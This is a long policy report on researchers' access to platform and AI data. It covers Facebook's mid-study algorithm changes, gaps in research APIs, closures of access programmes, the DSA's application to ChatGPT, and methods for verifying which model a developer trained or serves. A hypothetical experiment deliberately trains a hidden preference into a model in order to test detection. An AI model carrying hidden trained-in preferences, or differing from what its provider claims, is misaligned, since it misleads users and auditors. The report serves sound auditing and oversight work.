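A dataset can include everyone and still mislead researchers if the company changes its product during the study. A dispute over the 2020 election study, in which academics worked with Meta's staff, is about this problem.

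In one of the study's papers, published in *Science* in 2023, Guess and colleagues compared two groups of Facebook users between 24 September and 23 December 2020. One group saw posts in reverse chronological order, and the other kept the usual algorithm. Untrustworthy content made up a 40.9 percent smaller share of what the algorithm group saw, which suggested that the algorithm reduced people's exposure to it.

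But Facebook changed the algorithm. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the company made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes during the experiment, designed to show people less news from untrustworthy sources after the election. The researchers used the URLs dataset to measure views of more than a thousand news sources, and found that the share of views that went to untrustworthy ones was about 24 percent lower from 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021.

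A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose untrustworthy content made up 10 percent of the chronological feed and 5.9 percent of the algorithmic one. If the emergency changes had cut the second figure by 24 percent throughout the experiment, the normal algorithm would have shown 7.8 percent. That is 22 percent less than in the chronological feed, instead of 41 percent less. If the changes began on 3 November, they covered only a little over half of the experiment, and the difference would be about 32 percent. In both cases the algorithm shows less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, but the difference is smaller than the paper reported.

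The effect is uncertain because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, and the public doesn't know when most of the 63 changes started or what each one did. A surge in false stories after the election could also have hidden part of the drop.

Guess and colleagues stood by their conclusions, replying that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook was using at the time and that their paper had warned that a different algorithm might give different results. Meta told Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, that it had been forthcoming about the changes. Michael Wagner, the study's independent observer, told Thorp that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them widely, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*.

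Thorp decided that the paper did not need a correction. *Science* instead published an editorial to alert people who cited the paper to the concerns, according to *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, Slashdot's repost of a Wall Street Journal story. A later critique, *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, objects that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the changes.

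Meta may well have been open about the changes, but readers can't tell from a public announcement which ones affected a particular experiment. Bagchi and colleagues note that the academics registered their plans in advance, while platforms don't register changes to their algorithms. A dated list of those changes would have let the academics analyse the weeks before and after the election separately.

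### How much the platforms' research tools leave out

Meta and TikTok now give researchers public data through dedicated tools. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) checked whether these tools include the posts that users see. They ran controlled accounts on Instagram before the 2024 US election and on TikTok before the 2025 German election, recorded more than 4,000 recommended posts, and searched for them in the research tools. They could retrieve about 75 percent of the TikTok posts and 50 percent of the Instagram posts.

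Most of the Instagram gap came from Meta's minimum follower count, which was then 25,000. The minimum of 1,000 that Meta introduced in November 2024 would have excluded 11 percent of the posts, and the current minimum of 100 would exclude 2.5 percent. The 50 percent figure is therefore out of date, but researchers who used the tool before Meta lowered the minimum may have missed small accounts that Instagram was promoting.

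Other gaps are harder to fix. When Bekavac and Mayer looked for the TikTok posts again in March 2025, only 54 percent of the political ones were still online, compared with 79 percent of the rest. Users have a right to delete their posts, but researchers who collect data late will see less of the material that moderators removed. The tools never include temporary posts such as Instagram Stories. They also omit labels that a user's browser receives, some of which appear to show whether the platform has fact-checked a post or limited its spread.

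The study covers only a few weeks of political content on a handful of accounts, so the percentages may not hold for other topics. *TikTok's Research API* (Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test of TikTok's tool, which started with about 260,000 videos from volunteers' viewing histories. The researchers could not get information on about one in eight of them, even though they were public. The missing videos included adverts, videos by Canadian creators and one by TikTok's chief executive with more than 30 million views.

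A bug caused part of the trouble. When researchers requested a batch of up to 100 videos and one had been deleted, the tool sometimes left out others that were still public. The team had to request the remaining videos one by one, and at TikTok's limit of 1,000 requests a day, a full check would take about 64 days. TikTok's error messages did not distinguish a deleted video from one the tool had failed to find.

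The numbers attached to a video can be wrong too. Researchers studying the 2024 European elections found that TikTok's tool gave view and share counts far below those in the app, according to Tech Policy Press' *Researcher data access under the DSA*. TikTok appeared to fix that problem in September 2024. But Bai and Gu (2026), in *Harnessing big data hindered by bias*, still found view counts that were too low, and comment and share counts higher than those they collected by hand.

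Meta got a much better result when it tested its own tool in December 2024. It searched for about 50 English words and compared the results with an internal database. According to Meta's *Search quality approach*, the typical search returned 99 percent of the posts it should have. Meta and Bekavac and Mayer can both be right, because Meta counted only the posts that its rules made eligible, and the tool could return nearly all of those while missing half of what people see.

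Even a 1 percent gap can matter if the missing posts are unusual. Meta also checked whether the results matched its database on measures such as engagement and the kinds of people who had posted. It found no significant difference in 95 percent of the searches for Instagram posts, but in only 60 percent of those for Facebook posts. Meta says errors in its database may account for some of the differences. It gives no warranty that the data is accurate or complete, and its *Disclosures and disclaimers* makes researchers responsible for checking it.

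### Why statistical agencies are easier to trust

A statistical agency has less to gain than Facebook from leaving things out of the data it gives researchers. Facebook's data could show that the company had harmed an election, while a study of steel mills rarely embarrasses the officials who collected the data. A statistical agency's reputation also depends on accurate figures.

Agencies also look for their own mistakes. After each census, the Census Bureau surveys a sample of households to estimate how many people it missed, and publishes the result. It reported that the 2020 census undercounted Hispanic residents by about 5 percent. The Bureau also counts finding errors in its business register as a benefit of a research project, so an economist who finds that steel mills are missing from the register helps to justify the project.

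Researchers at a census center can check their data against the Census Bureau's published totals, which the Bureau computes from the same records. For example, an economist can add up the payroll of every mill in a state and compare the sum with the official figure. Small differences are normal because the Bureau alters some public figures to protect confidentiality, but a difference of half would be obvious immediately.

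Agencies can still make mistakes, and governments sometimes have an interest in how statistics look, but outsiders can use published totals and documentation to catch mistakes.

### Six ways to check

| Check | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A second source | Compare the data with figures from elsewhere, as Giglietto did | Errors that both sources share |
| Known totals | Compare the number of records with a reliable count | Errors that leave the total unchanged |
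| Test records | Look up items that should be there | Gaps that affect other kinds of items |
| A changelog | Read a dated list of what the provider changed | Changes that the provider didn't record |
| An audit | Let an independent expert inspect the original system | Problems outside the auditor's instructions |
| Penalties | Fine the provider for false or incomplete data | Mistakes that nobody discovers |

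A second source is most useful when the provider produced it for another purpose. Facebook also produced the public report, but through a different process, so the report didn't repeat the error. Meta still publishes this report, the *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026), which links to a page that lists corrections.

Outsiders can sometimes count the records themselves. *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (2025) collected about 5.2 million videos posted in a single hour by working through the possible video ID numbers. Anyone who requests the same hour of videos from TikTok's research tool could compare the two counts.

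Known totals can also expose a broken experiment. The news site Upworthy gave researchers an archive of tests that were supposed to show different headlines to random groups of readers. Random groups should be about the same size, but in tests from June 2013 to January 2014, many were not. The researchers suspect that a cache of web pages kept serving the same headline for a while. *Correction to the Upworthy Research Archive* advises leaving those tests out of any study of cause and effect.

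For test records, Entrena-Serrano and colleagues chose ten public videos that TikTok's tool had failed to return, including one by Taylor Swift, and built a website that checks every day whether the tool returns them. If all ten suddenly appear, researchers know that TikTok has changed something. But a provider could fix only those ten videos, so researchers should keep some test records secret.

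Audits and penalties need a basis in law or in a contract. The DSA allows fines of up to 1 percent of worldwide turnover for giving a regulator incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. But a researcher who gets faulty data directly from a platform would probably have to persuade a regulator that the platform had broken Article 40.

### What can go wrong when a provider trains a model

If the test in the tea experiment finds no hidden preference in the retrained model, the test may not work on this model, or the developer may have done something that the team doesn't know about.

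| What the developer might have done | How it could mislead the team |
|---|---|
| Trained a smaller or older model | The result applies to the wrong model |
| Filtered out some conversations | The preference is weaker than the team intended |
| Added its own training examples | The model has also learned to be open about its preferences |
| Placed a safeguard or hidden instructions around the model | The team is partly testing those |
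| Updated the model halfway through | The two models differ in more than the tea training |

All of these could have innocent explanations. A developer may screen every training file for dangerous content, or add safety examples to every run. The update is similar to Facebook's emergency changes in 2020, which affected the control group.

The team can catch some of these problems by itself. If it uploads 3,000 conversations of about 200 tokens each and asks for three passes over them, the developer's log should show about 1.8 million tokens of training. If the log shows 1.2 million, a third of the training is missing.

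The team could also add test records throughout the file, such as invented facts about a tea company, and ask the trained model about them. If its answers include facts from the first half of the file but none from the second, the developer may have used only the first half. But a filter that removes particular kinds of conversation might leave these harmless facts in place, so correct answers don't prove that the developer used the whole file.

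The team could also train another copy on conversations about drinks that express no preference. If this copy also becomes unusually open about itself, the change must come from the training process or something the developer added, rather than from the tea examples. This requires one extra training run, which the team would need anyway to show that the tea examples caused the effect.

### Testing which model is answering

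Statistical tests can help a researcher decide whether two sets of answers came from the same model. The simplest compares how often one word appears in each set. Suppose a team is meant to be testing the original model, but the developer's system mistakenly sends some of its questions to the retrained one. The original suggests tea 5 percent of the time, and the retrained model 40 percent. The table shows how many answers the team would need, both from the model it is testing and from a trusted copy of the original, to have an 80 percent chance of noticing the error. The figures assume a 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

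| Questions that go to the retrained model | How often the team sees "tea" | Answers needed from each |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 40% | About 22 |
| One in seven | 10% | About 435 |
| One in 35 | 6% | About 8,200 |

The team would notice a complete mix-up within minutes, but detecting an occasional one would take thousands of questions, even if the team already knew which word to count.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that compares whole answers. It takes two answers to the same question and counts the positions at which they have the same token. It then calculates

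average matches within set A + average matches within set B − 2 × average matches between A and B

If the same model wrote both sets, the result should be close to zero. Suppose two answers from the same set match at 30 positions on average, but an answer from A and one from B match at only 27. The result is 30 + 30 − (2 × 27) = 6. The researcher then calculates how often chance would produce a number that large.

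With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test typically had a 77 percent chance of detecting that someone had compressed a model or added a hidden watermark to its text. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass over 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test used passages from Wikipedia. Gao and colleagues then ran the test on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those produced by the weights Meta had released, and each check cost less than a dollar.

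A difference can appear even when a service is using the right model, because honest providers choose different settings for how varied the answers are, and some add default instructions. In *API-TAIL* (2026), researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies adapted the test by Gao and colleagues, and a newer one from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), so that neither would raise a false alarm over normal differences in settings. With 200 requests, neither adapted test could detect that a provider was sending 10 percent of them to a different model.

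The company's own method first adjusts for settings that affect all the answers, then counts the individual answers that the advertised model would still be very unlikely to produce. At the same 10 percent rate, it detected a model from another company every time or nearly every time. The previous release of the same model was much harder to detect. In one set of tests with short answers, the chance of detection was 33 percent with 200 requests and 62 percent with 400. In another set, which used one supplier's copy of that older release, the method never detected it at this rate.

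The newer method would therefore be good at catching a crude substitution but could miss a quiet update, which would worry a research team most. It also requires the advertised model's weights, so outsiders could use it on Llama, but only the developer or an auditor with access to the weights could use it on a closed model.

Checking whether a model has changed since last month is easier, because the researcher can compare its answers with last month's. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that repeatedly requests a single token and records the probabilities the model gives to the possible tokens. A shift in the average probabilities can reveal a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. This works only if the developer shows the probabilities, which Anthropic did not do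 in 2025.

A very sensitive test also detects harmless changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists fine-tuning, compression and new default instructions among the changes such tests are meant to detect. The team would learn that something had changed, but would have to ask the developer what it was.

### What only the developer or an auditor can confirm

Every test that identifies a model needs a trusted copy for comparison, and nobody outside the developer has one for a closed model the developer has just retrained. The tea team can show that its model's answers express a liking for tea and that the model stayed the same all month, but the team can't show that the developer started from the right version, used every conversation and added nothing else.

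An auditor inside the developer could check much more. Models generate text partly at random, and a number called a seed fixes the random choices. An auditor who has the seed and the weights can repeat a request and should get almost the same answer. *DiFR* (2025) explains that this is a stronger check than comparing general patterns, because few models can reproduce a particular answer even when many produce similar patterns.

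The training itself can be checked in a similar way. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a system that starts from a hash of the original weights, a short code that would change if anyone altered them. The developer commits to the hash, the training file and the settings. The customer can then verify that the new model came from training the original weights on that file with those settings. This would expose missing or added examples. But someone trustworthy still has to confirm that the hash belongs to the model the researchers asked for.

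Special hardware could also prove which model produced an answer. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that developers would have to install it. Researchers therefore can't rely on it unless the agreement requires it.

To learn why a developer filtered an example or what its safeguards do, someone has to read the developer's internal records and question its staff, because researchers can't learn this from any of these methods.

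### A record for every training run

An agreement on training access should require the developer to give the team a signed record of each run. It should include:

- the exact version of the original model, with a hash;
- how many examples the team sent, how many the developer used, and why it dropped the others;
- whether the developer added any examples or changed the settings;
- which safeguards and default instructions were active when the team questioned the model;
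- the date of every later change to the model or its safeguards.

If a developer has good reasons to keep its safety examples secret, it could tell the team only how many it added (say, 2,000) and let an independent auditor read them. The auditor should also pick a few projects at random and repeat part of the training from the original files. Because the developer won't know which projects the auditor will pick, it has a reason to keep all its records accurate.

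The agreement should also cover honest mistakes. If the developer finds one, it should tell every affected team within a few days and repeat their training free of charge. The developer could owe the team a fixed payment for a minor record-keeping failure. If it knowingly supplies the wrong model, the auditor should publish a finding and the penalty should be much larger. Researchers should publish the record with their paper so that readers can see which results are affected if someone later discovers an error.

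## Do voluntary programmes last, and do legal mandates last longer?

Companies can end voluntary programmes whenever they like, as Twitter did when it ended its free research access with a week's notice. Legal mandates are harder to abolish, but they can go for years without working. In 2025 four US statistical agencies stopped taking or reviewing some applications because they lacked staff or money, although the law requires them to process applications.

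### Twitter's free access

Before 2023, qualified academics could collect 10 million tweets a month for free and search Twitter's full archive, according to Computing's *Twitter confirms*. On 2 February 2023 the company announced that free access would end on 9 February. Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter a few months earlier, said the aim was to limit abuse by "scammers & opinion manipulators" (Hendrix, 2023, *Twitter API Changes Set to Disrupt Public Interest Research*).

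Kaicheng Yang of Indiana University doubted that this would work. Yang helped develop Botometer, a tool that detected automated Twitter accounts, and told Hendrix that many bot makers run their accounts through simulated phones, so restricting the research interface would barely affect them but would stop people from studying them. Revenue was probably a bigger reason. Libby Hemphill of the University of Michigan accepted that Twitter needed to make money but called a week's notice "ridiculous", because researchers can't rewrite their software or raise funds that quickly.

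By the end of the year, $100 a month bought 10,000 tweets, a thousandth of the old free allowance. CJR's *Q&A* (2023) describes a survey of 167 researchers. They reported more than 100 projects cancelled, halted or moved to other platforms, and about half worried about legal trouble if they kept studying the company. The survey covered only researchers affected by the changes, so it doesn't show what share of all Twitter research stopped. But Botometer, whose figures Musk had once quoted, had effectively stopped working.

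Some researchers paid nothing or as little as $200 a month for a larger feed, a random tenth of each day's tweets, under contract. 9to5Mac's *Delete Twitter data, or pay $42K/month, company tells academics* (2023) reports that they had to start paying $42,000 a month or delete the data they had already collected. Their contracts with Twitter's previous management already included the deletion clause. It must have seemed harmless when the company welcomed research, but the new owner could enforce it.

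### CrowdTangle and its replacement

Journalists and academics used CrowdTangle to follow how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Facebook bought the tool in 2016, disbanded its team in 2021 and stopped accepting new users in 2022, according to Engadget's *Meta sets a date for killing off CrowdTangle*. In March 2024 Meta announced that it would close the tool on 14 August. This gave existing users five months to download their data, much longer than Twitter had allowed.

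Meta said closing CrowdTangle would let it focus on a new tool, the Meta Content Library, which it had designed partly to meet new legal requirements on sharing data. This is plausible, since the Digital Services Act's rule on public data had taken effect in 2023, but the law can't be the whole explanation because Meta disbanded CrowdTangle's team the year before the EU adopted it. People had also used CrowdTangle to study conspiracy theories and fake news on Meta's platforms, which embarrassed the company.

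The Content Library is open to fewer people. Applicants must belong to an academic or nonprofit institution and do scientific or public interest research, so commercial newsrooms lost access. Meta's Nick Clegg called the library "a very good-faith effort", according to OPB's *Meta shutters tool used to fight disinformation, despite outcry* (2024). Hundreds of researchers said it was not yet good enough. Rebekah Tromble of George Washington University told the Wall Street Journal that Meta had a record of "making big promises to researchers, getting positive press coverage, and then backtracking" (Scire, 2024).

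The law gave Meta a reason to build the new tool, but it required less access than Meta already offered. Article 40(12) covers researchers independent of commercial interests, so Meta could exclude newspapers and still comply.

People outside Europe have benefited too. NetLab UFRJ's *Threads*, from a Brazilian research group, treats the Content Library as a single tool for Brazil, the EU and the UK, while Meta's ad archive differs between regions. But European law would not stop Meta from closing the library to Brazilians who study only Brazil.

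Meta has already changed one part of the arrangement that protected researchers. A data archive at the University of Michigan used to review applications for the library independently, but since December 2025 researchers have applied to Meta itself, according to SOMAR (2026), the university's social media archive. They can still analyse the data on the university's secure system, but in 2026 the university planned to start charging new users $1,000 to set up an account and $371 a month, or $5,452 for the first year.

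### What remains of Social Science One

Researchers can still apply for the Facebook links dataset through Social Science One. More than 90 universities have signed the data agreement, which Facebook calls "strictly non-negotiable", according to Social Science One's *Request for Proposals*. But the data ends on 31 October 2022, so it covers the 2020 US election but not the 2024 one. Meta's *Other research tools and data catalogue* (2025) does not explain why the company stopped adding to the dataset. The German institute GESIS, which tracks changes to that catalogue, found no update up to August 2026.

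The dataset has probably survived because it costs little to keep and is too old to show what Facebook is doing now. Meta's Data for Good programme gives hundreds of organisations maps and survey tools for work such as vaccination campaigns and disaster relief. It has lasted because this work brings Meta good publicity and rarely produces findings that embarrass the company.

A pilot on the well-being of teenagers and young adults on Instagram is a harder test of Meta's willingness to share data, because the studies could show that Instagram harms these users. The nonprofit Center for Open Science runs the pilot with Meta, which does not choose the researchers or influence their questions. The users in each study agree to share their data, and researchers submit their plans for review before they have results. These rules protect the studies Meta has agreed to, but they don't oblige it to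 continue after the pilot.

### Agencies that could not keep up with the law

The US Evidence Act, passed in 2018, created the legal basis for the Standard Application Process. The Act requires common criteria, time limits for decisions and a way to appeal. The table shows what happened at the four agencies that restricted access in 2025, according to NCSES and the agencies' own notices.

| Agency | What it stopped in 2025 | Latest known position |
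|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) | Access to all but six datasets | Reopened one more dataset in April 2026 |
| Center for Behavioral Health Statistics and Quality | New applications for its national drug survey | Planned to resume reviews in January 2026 |
| National Center for Education Statistics | New applications and reviews | Still closed in August 2026 |
| The tax service's statistics division | Its yearly application window | Took applications in September 2026 |

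The behavioral health center had the shortest planned pause. It finished reviewing the applications it had already received and kept checking the results of existing projects, so its researchers could still publish.

BLS was much harsher on researchers who had already started. Its *Notice of Suspension of some Restricted Data Access* (2025), dated 9 June, kept access open only to the National Longitudinal Surveys of Youth, which follow groups of Americans from their youth into later life and accounted for about 80 percent of applications. BLS cancelled almost all projects under way on its other datasets, so an economist halfway through a study of how companies set prices would have had to stop.

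BLS exempted projects on fatal workplace injuries, which could continue until June 2026. It began taking new applications for that data in April 2026, according to its *Reopening of CFOI Research File Applications* (2026), but kept the other suspensions because it lacked resources. The June 2025 notice did not mention a transition period. NCSES dates the suspension to July, so some researchers may have had a few weeks to prepare, but others may have had less time than Twitter gave its users.

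### Access without anyone to approve the results

Between November 2024 and August 2025, the education center's career staff fell from roughly 100 to three. It has since grown to about a dozen. *No One to Hand It To* (Grim, Snyder and Arora, 2026) surveyed 91 people who had left and received 71 replies. More than two thirds of respondents said they knew things about their work that at most two colleagues also knew. In March 2025 the Education Department gave staff ten days' notice that it would put them on leave and disable their accounts, which left little time to write down what they knew.

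Several people at the organisation that ran the survey used to work for the center and also answered the survey, so they have an interest in showing what the center lost. But its closure to new applicants is not in dispute, since the Standard Application Process lists reviews as paused "until further notice". Rebuilding may still be possible, since more than four in ten respondents said they would definitely or probably return.

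The department had also planned to end remote access for researchers already using the center's data. Two research organisations sued in April 2025, according to *Big Win* by Public Citizen, which represented them. The department dropped the plan at the end of June.

The researchers had their data back but couldn't publish their findings. Officials had to check every paper for confidential student information, and The Hechinger Report found that nobody was left in the department to do it. NCSES later said that the center was providing some of these checks. Research can therefore stop even when the data remains available, if the provider loses the people who approve the results.

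The lawsuit continued over the wider cuts. In February 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss claims that the department had broken its legal duties by halting research and data collection, according to Bloomberg Law's *Education Department Fails to Escape Suit Over Research Cuts* (2026). The judge did not decide whether the claims were true. But the researchers could point to a legal duty, which academics who lost Twitter's free feed could not do because the company had provided it voluntarily.

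### Why the tax programme stopped

Researchers who work directly with the IRS's statistics division become its employees for up to two years at a time, so the freeze on personnel work kept them out even though they are unpaid. The division did not open applications in 2025, and 27 months passed between its June 2024 application window and the next one, in September 2026. Those who applied in September will learn the result in January 2027, and the division will start onboarding successful applicants in February, according to the IRS's *2026 Joint Statistical Research Program Call for Proposals*.

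Johnson, in *Losing The SOI Joint Statistical Research Program Would Harm Tax Administration*, warned that the gap would mean fewer independent studies just as a major tax law took effect and the tax service lost a record number of staff. Researchers were still interested, and in October 2026 the division was reviewing 65 applications.

The pause did not cover tax information in the files at the census centers, according to the IRS's *2025 Joint Statistical Research Program application window postponed*. The economist studying steel mills could still have applied for business records there.

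The White House budget office did not punish any of the four agencies. Its policy is only to work with an agency that breaks the rules until the agency complies. The office told the agencies to post public notices, email affected researchers and report on their progress at least every eight weeks. Applicants could find out that an agency had closed, but the guidance could not replace the missing staff.

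The Census Bureau, which was not one of the four agencies, opened its research centers long before the Evidence Act. They have probably lasted because the projects improve the Bureau's data and the host institutions pay part of the cost. Dozens of these institutions would also have a reason to object if the Bureau tried to close the network.

### Laws that take years to start

The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in October 2022, but researchers couldn't apply for data under Article 40(4) until three years later. Nearly four years after adoption, coordinators had apparently not approved anyone. Despite delays, Facebook released its fuller links dataset less than two years after announcing its voluntary project.

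The mandate should still be harder to withdraw. Musk could end Twitter's free access on his own, but the European Parliament and the EU's member governments would have to agree to repeal Article 40. But X's appeal, which the US government has applied to support, could reduce researchers' access without changing the law's text.

American researchers have no comparable right to platform data. Before Twitter ended its free access, senators from both parties had introduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which Hendrix listed among the bills that would impose duties similar to Europe's. Boutopoulou reported in September 2026 that senators had reintroduced it, but Congress has not passed it.

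British researchers have no such right yet either, because the UK's 2025 law only allows the government to create an access scheme. According to Smart Data Research UK's *Final report* (2026), the taskforce that proposed an independent intermediary also wants platforms to keep providing their own data interfaces, especially for research that needs real-time data. Researchers would therefore still depend partly on how well companies run those interfaces.

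Where these laws are in force, they give researchers requirements they can enforce and usually a deadline for a decision. But the penalties often don't apply to the body that causes the delay. The EU can fine a platform for withholding data, but that fine doesn't speed up a coordinator that is slow to approve the request. The US agencies have deadlines but face no fine for missing them.

### Protecting a training project from closure

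OpenAI's decision to stop new fine-tuning jobs in January 2027 shows that training access can end too. A contract could protect researchers from most of the problems in these earlier programmes.

| What went wrong | What a training agreement should say |
|---|---|
| Twitter gave a week's notice | The developer gives twelve months' notice before it closes the programme |
| BLS cancelled projects under way | Teams can finish every approved project, including extra runs that journal referees request |
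| Twitter made researchers delete their data | Teams keep their training examples and any results the developer has released to them |
| The education center had nobody to check papers | An independent reviewer takes over if the developer does not respond within 30 days |
| Twitter's new owner changed its policy | Any company that buys the developer must honour the agreement |

Notice alone would be enough for the tea experiment, but not for a long study that repeats its test on each new generation of models. Suppose a developer approves a three-year study in January 2027 and announces that July that the programme will close in twelve months. The team would lose access in July 2028, 18 months before the end of the study. The right to finish approved projects would let the team keep its access for those 18 months.

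The developer would need an exception for emergencies. If a retrained model turned out to give usable instructions for a weapon, the developer should be able to stop that project the same day. It should then explain the danger to an independent panel within two weeks, and should not use one dangerous project as a reason to cancel harmless ones.

To help enforce these promises, a developer could deposit enough money with an independent trust to pay for every approved project, and lose the deposit if it closed the programme early. Researchers who lost access could use the money to repeat their experiments on a model with public weights, but that would be a poor substitute. The deposit should therefore be large enough that keeping the programme open costs the developer less than closing it.

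Governments could ask for the same terms without passing a new access law. An agency that buys AI services, or subsidises a developer's data centers, could require a fixed number of research training runs as a condition of the deal. That condition would end with the deal, so it should also cover projects still running at that point.

If lawmakers create a right to training access, they should set deadlines for both the developer and the regulator, and name another body to decide applications if the regulator misses its deadline. A fee on developers could pay for reviewers, but the tax service's experience suggests that an agency can be unable to bring in even unpaid workers. The law should therefore also let the regulator send applications to accredited outside reviewers.

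Developers would have more reason to keep a programme that also helped them. The Census Bureau asks researchers to improve its data in return for access, and a developer could ask for something similar. The tea team could give the developer its finished test and the training conversations, which the developer could use to check its next model for hidden preferences before release.

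## Does Article 40 already reach AI models?

Article 40 will soon cover one AI chatbot, ChatGPT. The European Commission designated it under the DSA on 31 August 2026, so researchers should be able to request data about it from around the start of 2027. The law probably entitles them to records of how ChatGPT works and how people use it, but it gives them little basis for demanding that OpenAI train a model.

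### How ChatGPT became a search engine

ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot the European Commission has designated, according to Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. The Commission classified it as a very large online search engine, a category that previously contained only Google Search and Bing. The Commission's list of designated services shows 159.1 million average monthly EU users for ChatGPT, 119 million for Bing and 364 million for Google Search. OpenAI supplied the ChatGPT figure, which counts only people who use ChatGPT's search function.

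The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format". Six months before the designation, *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argued that ChatGPT clearly fits this definition when it searches the web, because the results don't have to be a list of links. The paper also cited a recital of the AI Act that describes web-searching chatbots as possible search engines. Recitals are explanatory notes at the start of an EU law that guide how courts read it but create no duties.

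The Commission has explained its reasoning only briefly. In its announcement, which EACCNY reprinted, it calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that answers people's questions, "including by searching the web". It had not published the full decision by 6 November. In Leibniz-HBI's *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT* (2026), the institute's Tobias Mast considers the classification reasonable. But he points out that the DSA was written for services that distribute other people's content, so some of its rules fit a chatbot poorly.

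OpenAI has four months from the designation to comply, until the end of December according to PPC Land (2026). No court challenge seems to be public yet. Companies have a little over two months to challenge a designation, so that period has probably ended, but the EU's courts usually take some weeks to publish new cases.

OpenAI has followed the DSA's basic rules for search engines since 2024, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine. It now also has to assess the risks of its service, pay for independent audits, publish an archive of its adverts and give researchers data.

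### What researchers could request

OpenAI has its EU base in Ireland, so the Irish regulator will decide on requests for non-public data. Most examples of such data in the Commission's delegated act come from social media and online shopping, but several have close equivalents in ChatGPT.

| Research question | What to request from OpenAI | Closest example in the delegated act |
|---|---|---|
| Does ChatGPT favour some newspapers before an election? | The pages it retrieved, the ones it cited and how often people opened them | Data on content recommendations |
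| Do people in distress get safer answers from a new version? | Results of the safety tests OpenAI ran before launch | Results of tests on new features |
| Why did ChatGPT start refusing a certain kind of question? | A dated record of changes to the model, its default instructions and its filters | Changelogs of content moderation systems |
| How much do some people rely on it for medical advice? | Usage histories without names | Users' engagement histories |

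The record of changes would be especially useful. Researchers lacked one when they tried to work out how Facebook's emergency changes had affected the 2020 election study.

The data catalogue that OpenAI must publish should include data on the risks it has identified and what it has done about them. OpenAI has to assess these risks every year, and again before it launches any function likely to have a critical effect on them. Slaughter and May (2026) notes that this could be demanding for AI companies because they update their models often. Frequent assessments would also give researchers more test results to request.

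Usage histories would need the most protection, because people tell chatbots things they wouldn't post publicly. The regulator could require researchers to work in a secure environment. It could also approve a system like Anthropic's pilot, in which outside researchers saw only categories and percentages.

Researchers can request public data directly from OpenAI under Article 40(12), but little of ChatGPT is public, because each answer normally goes to one person. Lorente and Gardhouse point out that people can share a conversation through a link, but ChatGPT has no public directory of these conversations. It does have a searchable collection of custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with their own instructions. Researchers could study what these custom GPTs offer, but for most other questions they would need the regulator's approval.

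### The first request about an AI feature

AlgorithmWatch's request about Google's AI Overviews was among the first under Article 40(4) and seems to be the first about an AI feature. AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that appear above the links in search results. AlgorithmWatch asked how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google to read the summary. It worries that news organisations will lose the visits that fund their reporting.

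The summaries can also be wrong. In September 2025 AlgorithmWatch found several in which Olaf Scholz was still Germany's chancellor, months after he had left office. The group later found fewer summaries on political topics but couldn't tell whether Google had responded to a complaint or changed the feature for another reason.

Lorente and Gardhouse cite research which found that people are about half as likely to click on a link when they see an AI summary. Google's records could show whether this holds across the EU and which kinds of site lose the most clicks.

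AlgorithmWatch's request is probably still pending, since no coordinator had approved any application by mid-September 2026. PPC Land reports that applicants had withdrawn six of the eight applications the German coordinator received by the end of 2025, but it doesn't name the applicants. AlgorithmWatch applied through that coordinator and could be one of the six, though this seems unlikely because Vermeulen and Lemoine described the investigation as active in September.

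Even if the regulator approves AlgorithmWatch's request, the case won't settle whether researchers can get access to a model. AlgorithmWatch asked for ordinary traffic figures, and AI Overviews are part of Google Search, which the Commission designated in 2023.

### Is permission to fine-tune "data"?

Article 40(4) requires a designated service to "provide access to data". *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) points out that neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data". Annabell studied what 15 of the 25 services then designated told the Commission while it was drafting the delegated act. Amazon and Booking.com wanted "data" to mean only raw, quantitative datasets, while X objected to sharing raw data. Meta argued that companies should not have to create new data, for example by building systems to record it.

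Annabell worries that narrow definitions like these will exclude researchers in the humanities and social sciences who work with documents and other qualitative material. Training access would require a much broader definition than those researchers need. Whether Article 40 already covers AI models also depends on what the team behind the tea experiment asks for.

| Request to OpenAI | Is it "data"? | Main obstacle |
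|---|---|---|
| Results of OpenAI's own tests for hidden preferences | Almost certainly | Trade secrets |
| The weights of a model that ChatGPT uses | Possibly | Security and trade secrets |
| A new model trained on the tea conversations | Probably not | The model does not exist yet |

The best argument for training access starts with the weights, which are files OpenAI already has. The EU's Digital Markets Act, adopted a month before the DSA, defines data as "any digital representation of acts, facts or information", and a court might decide that weights fit this definition. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, tells applicants they can request any type of data if they meet the conditions, although its guidance is not legally binding. The European Commission also expects the kinds of data researchers need to change over time.

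The regulator could then have OpenAI place the weights in a secure environment on its own servers. If the regulator had not restricted which software researchers could use there, the tea team could argue that fine-tuning is its method of analysis and run the training itself. The team would then have training access, and OpenAI would not have to train anything.

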